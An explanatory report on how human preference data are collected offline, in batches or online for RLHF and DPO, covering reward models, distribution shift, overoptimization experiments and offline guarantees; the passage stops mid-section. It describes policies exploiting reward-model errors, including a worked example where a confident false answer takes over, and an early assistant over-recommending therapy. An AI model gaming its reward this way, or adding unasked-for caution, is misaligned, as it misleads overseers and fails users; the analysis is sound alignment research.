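# Offline and Online Collection of Human Preference Data: Guarantees, Evidence and Cost

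## What do offline, batched and online collection of preferences mean?

Human preference data are records of the choices people make between outputs of an AI system. For example, a person reads two answers to the same question, or watches two short clips of a simulated robot, and marks the better one. Developers train systems on these records when people can recognize good behavior, such as a helpful reply, a faithful summary or a backflip, but cannot easily write it down as a rule. This technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. In RLHF, the score is based on human judgments.

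*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models. It is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the work that follows a language model's initial training on raw text into three parts: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

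Preference fine-tuning requires costly human feedback, which a developer can collect entirely before training, in a few large batches between training runs, or continuously while the model changes. These schedules are called offline, batched and online collection, although authors disagree about which name fits which schedule.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. The developer gives the starting model a prompt, such as a request to summarize a news article, and draws two answers, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A rater reads both and picks one. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four answers at a time, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. They asked for choices instead of grades because people in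 their early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and because comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores in synthetic tests.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for any answer, including answers that nobody has compared. The popular bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

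$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points determines how often one is expected to beat the other. In Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic, one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

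A *reward model* estimates these scores. Developers often take a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the copy until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the winning answer, y_l for the losing one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

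averaged over all comparisons. A pair on which the winner scores one point higher contributes 0.31 to the loss. If the loser scores one point higher, the contribution is 1.31, so wrongly ordered pairs pull hardest on the model.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and comparisons can't determine that constant. Ziegler and colleagues chose to scale the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's answers. The formula also implies that the rate of rater errors approaches zero as the score difference grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is clear. Judgments of language are noisier still. Members of Ziegler's team agreed with one another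 on about 60% of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25%. The formula allows for this kind of noise because it predicts how often raters prefer each answer, not which one they will choose in a given comparison. Bai and colleagues found that reward models fitted to helpfulness comparisons alone predicted these frequencies very well, while models fitted to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident.

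Next comes the reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard choice of algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. No human reads these answers. The reward model is most reliable near the answers that raters compared, so developers charge the policy for moving away from its starting point:

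$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here π_ref is the starting model, the KL divergence D_KL measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. In practice the penalty is computed separately for each answer, as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Suppose the starting model gave some answer a probability of one in a thousand and the policy now gives it one in ten. The logarithm of that hundredfold rise is 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points of reward. Without this penalty the policy can drift toward bad answers that get high rewards, which the literature calls overoptimization.

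Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic, since they asked raters to judge only its style. Other teams have relied on the penalty far less. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty under a tenth of a point. They suspected they could have dropped it.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, starts from an established result about the objective above: for any reward r, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has an exact form,

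$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The term Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Estimating that sum is expensive, which limits the direct use of the formula. Solving for the reward instead gives

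$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss produces a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

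Training with direct preference optimization makes winning answers more probable relative to losing ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied scores rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

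DPO trains on a file of comparisons and does not need the policy to generate anything during training. In the original outline, the developer samples pairs of answers from the starting model and people label them. Rafailov and colleagues expected that many users would prefer to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune a substitute reference model, π_ref, on the preferred answers so that it at least resembles the source of the data.

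### Three questions inside the word "online"

When people call a training method online, they may be referring to any of three separate things: which model generated the answers, when a human judged them, or who chose the pair to compare.

Raters can compare answers from almost any source. Bai and colleagues gathered helpfulness data from three kinds of model in turn. The first 44,000 comparisons used a model that imitated a prompted assistant. The next 52,000 used a model that usually generated 16 candidates, and raters saw the ones that an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 used successive RLHF policies. Some datasets contain no model output. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 385,000 human preferences in which people wrote every response.

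When people judge answers is independent of which model wrote them. During a training run, a developer could hire raters to compare answers from a model two years old. The labels would be new but would provide little information about the policy in training. The opposite case is far more common: the policy generates a new answer during training, and a reward model immediately scores it using judgments that people made weeks earlier.

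Collecting preferences also requires a way to choose which answers raters see. Ziegler and colleagues simply drew samples. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, generated many candidate pairs, and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it hurt performance in some tasks. In the chat interface of Bai and colleagues, raters influenced the selection by writing the prompts and picking the answer from which each conversation continued. A developer can apply any of these selection rules equally well to a fixed set of old answers or to a live policy.

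### Four regimes

Developers use four arrangements, which differ in where the answers come from and when the labels are collected. Developers can also choose the pairs strategically in any of the four.

| Regime | Answers that people compare | When people judge | What the policy trains on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data only | Starting model or another fixed source | Before training | The same fixed answers | DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it |
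| Fixed labels with on-policy sampling | Starting model or another fixed source | Before training | Its own new answers, with scores from a frozen reward model | The offline runs of Ziegler and colleagues |
| Batched collection | Latest model, usually mixed with older data | Between training runs | Its own new answers, with scores from a reward model that developers retrain after each batch | The weekly updates of Bai and colleagues |
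| Fully online collection | Current policy | During the run | Its own new answers, with scores from a reward model that changes along the way | Christiano and colleagues; the online runs of Ziegler and colleagues |

*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) explains why on-policy sampling against a frozen reward model is possible. Ideally a person would react to every answer the policy gives, but that costs too much, so developers record a dataset of judgments and work from it. Learning only from records severely limits a robot, because the records do not show what would have happened after a different movement. A language model does not have this problem, because its environment is the text so far, and choosing a word just adds that word to the text. The policy can therefore keep trying new answers indefinitely using only computation, although the human judgments stay fixed.

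Batched collection alternates between gathering comparisons and retraining the models. Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had raters compare its answers, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. Because RLHF narrows the variety of a model's answers, they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the comparisons diverse. Lambert describes a similar schedule in commercial practice in *Preference Data*, a chapter in the web edition of his textbook, where a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection behind Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, as a case where this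 cycle worked.

In fully online collection, training continues while new preferences are collected, at least in principle. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy played the game or moved the robot and learned from the current reward estimate. In the second, a person chose between pairs of the policy's clips, each one to two seconds long. The third updated the reward estimate from those choices. Because the estimate kept changing, the team favored learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward.

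Ziegler and colleagues tied the labels to the progress of training more explicitly. Their policy trained on two million answers, and before answer number n the system had to hold at least

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - (1 - n/N_\pi)^2\right)$$

labels, where N₀ is the number at the start, N the final number and N_π the two million. If raters fell behind, training paused. The schedule is front-loaded: by the midpoint of training, three quarters of the labels that come after the start must already be in. The team trained the reward model once at the outset and 19 more times along the way, each time from a fresh start on all the labels so far. If N equals N₀, no labels arrive after the start, and the formula describes their offline case.

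The line between batched and online collection is partly one of degree, since even this system updated its reward model in steps. Collection can reasonably be called online if a label on a policy's answer can still change the training run that produced the answer, as it could for Ziegler's team. Under a weekly cycle of retraining, collection is batched because a label improves only the next model.

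### The same words for opposite things

The terms "offline" and "online" come from reinforcement learning theory, where their meanings are settled. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines online learning as learning from data that an agent gathers by interacting with an environment, and offline learning as learning from a static dataset with no further interaction. In preference learning the terms are ambiguous, because the environment could be either the human rater or the reward model. A training run against a frozen reward model is offline if the environment is the rater, but online if it is the reward model.

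Gao and colleagues note that "online" and "offline" "lack a unified definition" in work on language models. For simplicity they treat the reward model as part of the environment, which makes RLHF online and DPO offline, but they note that other researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Sun calls this form of RLHF online inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from examples, then optimizing it) with offline data. Gao and colleagues add that the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether training is online, since DPO can run online whenever a judge is available to compare freshly generated answers.

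Batched collection has been called both offline and online. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining their models, and called this the offline setting. Two years later, Bai and colleagues called a similar scheme "iterated online RLHF". They warned that this use of "online" was unconventional because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the same one.

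The term "on-policy" is also ambiguous. By the definition of Gao and colleagues, comparisons of the starting model's answers become off-policy as soon as training changes the model. Lambert reports that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, to mean data from the current family of models. Data from an earlier checkpoint in the same family is therefore on-policy in the looser sense but off-policy by Gao and colleagues' definition.

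These differences affect what it means to claim that online training beats offline training. The claim may mean that training on fresh answers scored by a frozen reward model beats DPO on a fixed dataset, in which case the gain takes computation but no additional human time. It could also mean that new human judgments beat old ones, in which case the gain has to justify the raters' wages and the wait for their judgments.

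In this report, "offline", "batched" and "online" describe when people compare answers. *Offline collection* means that people make all their comparisons before training, whether the policy then learns from them by DPO or generates new answers that a frozen reward model scores. *Batched collection* means that training runs alternate with large batches of comparisons, including some on the latest model's answers, as in the projects of Stiennon and Bai. *Online collection* means that people judge the current policy's answers continuously while it trains. *On-policy sampling* refers only to where the training answers come from, regardless of who or what scores them, and *active query selection* refers only to how pairs are chosen for raters.

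## Why does feedback on an earlier model's answers lose value as training goes on?

A comparison gives a reward model evidence about the two answers a rater read, and weaker evidence about similar answers. As training changes what the policy writes, earlier comparisons remain accurate records of what people preferred but provide less evidence about the policy's current answers. This is called *distribution shift*, where a model receives inputs that differ systematically from the ones used to fit it. Reinforcement learning makes the mismatch more harmful because it moves the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

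### From a gap in the data to a bad answer

If raters compare only the starting model's answers, fitting the reward model to their choices corrects its errors only on the kinds of answer they see. The starting model gives some kinds of answer so rarely that raters never see them. The reward model has to extrapolate to score those, and some of its scores will be too high and others too low.

These errors hardly matter at first, because the policy almost never gives the misjudged answers. As reinforcement learning proceeds, it gives underrated answers even less often and overrated answers more and more often. Training therefore concentrates the policy on overrated answers even when the reward model errs equally in both directions. The scores stay wrong because nobody reads the new answers.

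An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Imagine a prompt with only three possible answers. An ordinary answer is worth 0 points and a good one is worth 1, and the reward model scores both correctly. The third answer is confident and false. It is worth −2, but the reward model gives it 3. The starting model gives the ordinary answer 90% of the time, the good one 9.99% and the flawed one 0.01%. A thousand comparisons contain 2,000 answers, and the chance that the flawed answer appears among them at all is about 18%. The formula for the best policy under a reward model, in which a smaller β means harder optimization, gives these results:

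| Policy | Share of good answers | Share of flawed answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 44% | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.25 | 24% | 72% | 2.40 | −1.20 |

Moderate optimization almost quadruples true quality. Further optimization ruins the policy even though the reward model's average score keeps rising, a problem called overoptimization. A strong KL penalty prevents this, but at β = 1 it also limits the good answer to 23%.

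New comparisons would fix the problem because they would include the flawed answer, which the old comparisons probably don't contain. At β = 0.5 that answer makes up 2.4% of the policy's output, so a thousand comparisons, each between two of the current policy's answers, would include it about 48 times.

### What Bai and colleagues measured

Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimization without collecting new labels. They split the comparisons gathered before their weekly collection began into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. The policy had found answers that this model overrated because of peculiarities in its half of the data. Larger reward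 models were less prone to this.

The test probably understates the problem. Both halves of the data contained answers from the same early models, so both reward models lacked data on the same kinds of answer and could make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for this reason.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Under that relationship, doubling the gain in reward requires four times the divergence, so each additional point of reward moves the policy further from the answers that people compared than the previous point did.

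The harmlessness data had no examples at the top of the quality range, because raters tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. The data contained plenty of bad replies but little evidence of what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores climbed to the upper edge of the scores in the data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have raters choose the best reply instead of the worst in future.

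Reward models can also fail on text from an unfamiliar source. Bai and colleagues trained theirs only on answers written by models, then tested them on comparisons that included answers written by people. The best reward model ranked 86% of the comparisons correctly but made a few confident errors. In the worst one, it scored a polished explanation of American presidential elections that contained false numbers far above an answer admitting ignorance.

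The team's final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of held-out pairs from the earliest models, 70% of pairs from models whose answers an early reward model had filtered, and 67% of pairs from the RLHF policies. The fall shows that raters' choices are harder to predict when both answers are good. It doesn't show the effect of old data, because this reward model had trained on all three kinds of pair. Bai and colleagues give three reasons for a similar drop among high-scoring pairs: the differences are subtler, the dataset contains fewer such pairs, and their scores lie closer together. Collecting more comparisons of good answers directly addresses only the shortage of data. Still, the figures suggest that early comparisons lose value even if they remain correct, because a policy that already avoids clumsy answers gains little from more evidence that they are bad.

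Bai and colleagues also compared the reward model's predictions with human judgment. Raters chose between snapshots of a policy from different points in training, and the team converted the choices to Elo ratings. The reward model's scores significantly overestimated those ratings, partly because of the prompts. The reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas in the human test the models being compared had written every earlier assistant turn. When the team scored the raters' actual conversations instead, much of the gap disappeared. So a dataset's prompts can go out of date as well as its answers, and new comparisons on old prompts would not capture that change.

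### Are the answers stale, or the labels?

It matters whether feedback loses value because the answers are old or because the judgments are old, since new answers require only computation but new judgments require people. To find out which, an experiment has to keep the judgments fixed and change only the answers.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model to predict the human choices, then used it to relabel every pair. This model, which they call the golden preference model, replaced human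 raters from then on, both as the source of labels and as the final judge.

Both arms of the experiment started from the same relabeled comparisons. In the offline arm, the policy trained directly on these fixed pairs. In the online arm, the team first used the pairs to train a smaller preference model, a variant of a reward model that reads two answers together and predicts which one wins. The policy then generated its own pairs, and the preference model labeled them. Tang and colleagues call this arm online, although it added only on-policy sampling and received no judgments from the simulated rater after training began.

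The two arms used the same loss, IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. IPO sets a target for the gap and penalizes the policy for missing it in either direction. With β at 0.1, the value in the team's standard runs, the target is 5. The policy should therefore make the winner about 148 times more likely, relative to the loser, than the starting model did. (The paper's main text prints the target as β/2, but its appendix and its statement that a larger β regularizes more strongly both imply 1/(2β).)

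To compare policies fairly, Tang and colleagues measured how much each had trained by its KL divergence from the starting model, which they treated as a budget, following earlier work on overoptimization. They plotted each policy's win rate over a fixed opponent at every level of divergence. They tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths for the offline arm, but used only one group of settings for the online arm. The extra tuning should have favored offline training.

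In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew, which is the pattern of overoptimization. The online arm generally did better at the same divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness.

Unlike an agent that learns more about a game's rules and true score as it keeps playing, the online arm learned nothing new about the simulated rater's preferences. Its labels came from a model trained on the same comparisons that the offline arm had. Stale training answers therefore cause some of the harm by themselves, and a developer can fix that part without collecting new labels from raters.

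The smaller preference model also predicted the golden model's choices less and less accurately as the policy drifted from the original data, so its labels became less reliable. Tang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the online arm eventually declined, even though on-policy sampling had raised its peak.

### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues then tested five reasons why on-policy sampling might help.

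The most natural explanation was *data coverage*, meaning that a changing policy generates more varied answers than a fixed dataset contains. Researchers tested this by saving every pair from an online run, with its label, and training a new policy on the saved pairs in random order. If variety were the whole explanation, this policy should have matched the online one. It came close on Chat Arena, but on three other datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, so the benefit depends on the order. A policy seems to learn most from an answer at the stage of training when it would plausibly give that answer itself.

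Poor answers in the fixed dataset do not seem to fully explain why offline training does worse. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from a fully trained online policy with a high win rate, had the golden model label them, and ran offline training on the result. The trained policy improved only slightly on the starting model, and its win rate stayed low. According to the theory behind IPO, it should have surpassed the policy that wrote its training data. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the theory fails because it assumes that the data source gives every possible answer some probability. In practice, a strong policy writes only a narrow range of answers, which may be far from anything the starting model would write. Guarantees about training on fixed data depend heavily on formal versions of this coverage assumption.

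The third explanation was that offline policies might be less accurate classifiers than separate preference models. Offline training turns the policy itself into a classifier that ranks answers by the probability it assigns to them. Preference models did prove more accurate, reaching 70% to 90% on their training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But the team found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate among offline policies, and the online policies wrote better answers even though their accuracy on the fixed pairs stayed below 50%.

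Changes in the answers' probabilities may explain why a policy's ability to rank answers separates from its ability to write good ones. In every experiment, the policy became less likely to write the dataset's winning answers, and the drop was steepest in offline training. A policy can rank a pair correctly by making the winner unlikely and the loser even less likely. Since probabilities must add up to one, the lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has compared. On-policy training uses answers that the policy is already likely to give, so lowering the probability of a bad one directly changes what the policy writes.

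That behavior suggested that the loss function might be part of the cause. The team replaced IPO with a simpler loss, Best-of-2, which raises the probability of the winning answer and has no term for the losing one. The online arm still did better, except on Chat Arena, where offline training did about as well or slightly better. But the shuffled online data now matched the online arm. With this loss, coverage did explain the difference, so the importance of timing depends partly on the training algorithm.

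Finally, the team tested whether larger policies would eliminate the problem by increasing the policy's size from 770 million parameters to 3 billion and 11 billion while keeping the same preference model. On two of three tasks, larger policies trained on the shuffled online data came much closer to the online result. With ordinary offline training, the gap shrank much more slowly, and the team could not tell whether it would close or level off.

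No explanation accounted for the whole gap under IPO, so Tang and colleagues varied the fixed dataset directly. They built pairs using answers from the starting model, a policy partway through online training and a fully trained one. Making the two answers in a pair more different did not help by itself, and neither did improving both. Offline training worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model, which makes the data resemble the early part of an online run. This is useful to anyone commissioning a dataset, but it may not bring a large gain. No constructed dataset clearly beat the original, which already resembled the starting model's answers because the team had fitted that model to it.

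### What the experiment leaves open

Tang and colleagues deliberately left computing cost out of their comparison, although the online arm needed much more of it.

They also never tested the effect of new labels on the policy's answers. The closest they came was the fixed opponent, which they had trained online with the golden model as its labeler, so it received the simulated rater's judgments of its latest answers. They treated this opponent as the gold standard for performance, but they used it only as a benchmark for the other policies, not as a third arm. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much quality a developer can expect from a fixed number of additional human comparisons.

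The models had at most 11 billion parameters and were not state of the art even in 2024. The test prompts came from the training data, so the results do not cover new kinds of request. The policies, the labels and the judge all came from one model family, so a bias shared by all three could go unnoticed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that using public datasets and older models may have affected their conclusions.

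On-policy sampling may also add little when the fixed data already cover the answers that the reward model scores highest. Tang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Tajwar and colleagues, who found no clear online advantage under that condition. In that case, the policy can reach its best answers without leaving the region that the comparisons cover.

### The case for training on fixed data

Offline training did better in an earlier test with human judges. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with implicit language Q-learning, an offline method that uses only recorded answers to train extra parts of the model to estimate the reward that will follow each word. The researchers trained models with up to 20 billion parameters on summarization and helpful dialogue, and people compared each one with a model of the same size that had only imitated example answers.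 On dialogue, both methods won at least 60% of these comparisons. On summarization, PPO won more than 70% at the two largest sizes, and the offline method did slightly worse. The offline method needed a fraction of the computing power, in part because generating fresh answers during PPO can take ten times as long as learning from them.

Havrilla and colleagues also observed less overoptimization in the offline runs. PPO heavily overfitted the reward model if training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak, and it needed large batches and early stopping. The offline method never optimized against a reward model. It assigned +1 to each winning answer and −1 to each losing one, which worked better than using a reward model's scores on the same answers. They suggest this is because the reward model sometimes ranked the two answers wrongly, while the simple values always matched the human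 choice. Recorded answers have the advantage that the rater's verdict can be used directly.

The results support only a modest claim, because judges compared each method with an imitation baseline and not with the other method, and the observation about overfitting was qualitative. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that offline methods "still do not achieve the same performance as PPO".

A more recent defense concerns the loss functions in these tests. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, observe that most evidence for online training comes from comparisons with DPO and its relatives. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if the starting model already answers some prompts ideally and others badly, training with any of these losses cannot improve the bad answers without making the ideal ones worse. This happens because the losses depend on the policy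 only through how far it has moved from the starting model on each pair, and for almost any preference data some movement lowers the loss. Training therefore moves the policy even on prompts where it should not change.

If Hu and colleagues are right, some of the disadvantage that researchers attribute to fixed data may come from the loss function. They proposed a new loss and used it to train Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own, the new loss won 20.3% of comparisons after a correction for answer length, against 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. Without the correction, the new loss and DPO both won 14.6%. But Hu and colleagues did not test an online method, so these results do not show that a better loss closes the gap with online training. Online training kept its lead on most datasets when Tang and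 colleagues used a Best-of-2 loss, which is outside the family that Hu and colleagues criticize.

Hu and colleagues also argue that improving DPO-style losses helps both offline and online training, because researchers who favor online training often recommend running those losses on fresh answers. They add that offline training is simpler, which matters for prototypes and small budgets.

### How old can a training answer be?

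Even on-policy training rarely uses answers from exactly the current policy. Lambert explains that when generating and learning take turns, one unusually long answer can delay a whole batch. Developers have therefore moved toward asynchronous training, in which some processors generate answers while others update the policy. By the time an answer reaches the learning step, the policy has changed. These systems offer a natural test of how stale answers can be before training suffers.

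Tang and colleagues had already found that performance held steady when they shuffled their data lightly and dropped only when they shuffled it more thoroughly. In *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on answers from an earlier version of the policy. They found that an online form of DPO tolerated the delay best, and that larger policies tolerated it better than smaller ones. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as a helpful chatbot in half the time of a synchronous run and matched its final performance. More aggressive shortcuts saved further computation but lowered quality.

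Delay causes trouble for a statistical reason. A policy can learn from an older policy's answers if it corrects for the difference, by weighting each answer with the ratio of its new probability to its old one. An answer that has become a hundred times more likely then counts a hundred times. Suppose a batch contains 99 answers with weight 1 and a single answer with weight 100. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

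$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

and here it gives 3.9. The batch of 100 carries about as much information as four answers, and one of them dominates the update.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts unstable training. Its method takes smaller learning steps when the effective sample size falls, and it stayed stable with answers up to 128 updates old. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025), which describes an asynchronous training system, warns that ordinary PPO can collapse under such delays. One common remedy is to ignore words whose probability has changed too much. *COPC* (2026) identifies a subtler error in how training credits each word, which depends on how well the answer turned out even though an older policy wrote the rest of it. Reweighting the word does not update this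 estimate of its credit, so the method corrects both the weight and the estimate.

Training on some tasks works well even with much older answers. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that reusing earlier answers matched or beat GRPO, a popular on-policy algorithm, on competition mathematics and programming, and used samples much more efficiently. Such findings transfer only partly to human preferences. A program that checks mathematical results is equally reliable whichever model wrote the solution, but a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers that people compared. This problem remains even if an asynchronous system can learn well from old answers that may be less relevant.

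If a policy can learn from an answer it wrote some updates ago, a rater's judgment of that answer should still be useful when it arrives, provided the policy has not changed much since. The KL divergence between the current policy and the one that wrote the answer is a better guide to this than the number of days, because a policy that is barely changing can use old comparisons for much longer than one that is changing quickly.

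## What can be guaranteed from a fixed set of comparisons?

Whether a developer needs new judgments at all depends on how good a policy the existing ones can produce. Theorists set up the problem as follows. A dataset holds n comparisons. For each one, a prompt x and two answers come from a fixed distribution μ, such as the starting model's output, and a rater picks the better answer. A learning method receives the dataset, asks raters nothing more, and returns a policy π̂. Its error is the gap in true quality between π̂ and the best policy π*:

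$$\text{gap} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r^*(x,y)\right]$$

Here r* is the hidden score behind the raters' choices. Some papers also subtract a KL penalty from J. A guarantee is a proof that the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A method's sample complexity is the smallest n for which the guarantee holds. Chen and colleagues define the term the same way for reinforcement learning in general.

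Even a large set of comparisons may contain no direct evidence about the best answer. Useful guarantees therefore depend on both the number of comparisons, n, and their coverage, which is how well they represent the answers a good policy would give.

### Why the highest estimate is a poor guide

Suppose raters compare each of three answers to a prompt against the same reference answer. Answer A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons and B wins 500 of 1,000. Answer C, which the data source rarely produces, wins all 4 of its comparisons by luck. A rule that picks the answer with the highest observed win rate picks C.

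When many answers are rarely compared, it is almost certain that a weak one will win all its comparisons by luck. An answer with a 40% chance of winning each comparison has a 2.6% chance of winning four in a row. Among a hundred such answers, each compared four times, there is a 93% chance that at least one wins all four. Picking the answer with the highest estimate therefore tends to select one with very little evidence behind it, as happens in overoptimization.

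The remedy is to count the uncertainty against each answer. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent yes-or-no results is likely to stray from the true rate. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a two-sided version of it to introduce the theory of learning from fixed data. In its one-sided form, the true win rate is above the following bound with probability at least 95%:

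$$\text{lower bound} = \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed win rate and 20 is 1/0.05.

| Answer | Wins | Observed win rate | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 500 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Choosing the answer with the highest lower bound, a principle theorists call *pessimism*, picks A. Pessimism can still pick a rare answer, since C would overtake A after eight straight wins.

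Assume that every observed win rate lies within its margin of the true rate. The pessimistic rule picks the answer with the highest lower bound, so that answer's true win rate is at least A's lower bound. A's lower bound is at most two of A's margins below A's true win rate, so the rule can lose at most 0.08 relative to A, however uncertain the win rates of B and C are. The same reasoning for the naive rule allows a loss of up to 0.65, the sum of A's and C's margins.

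### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage compares how often a policy gives an answer with how often the data source does:

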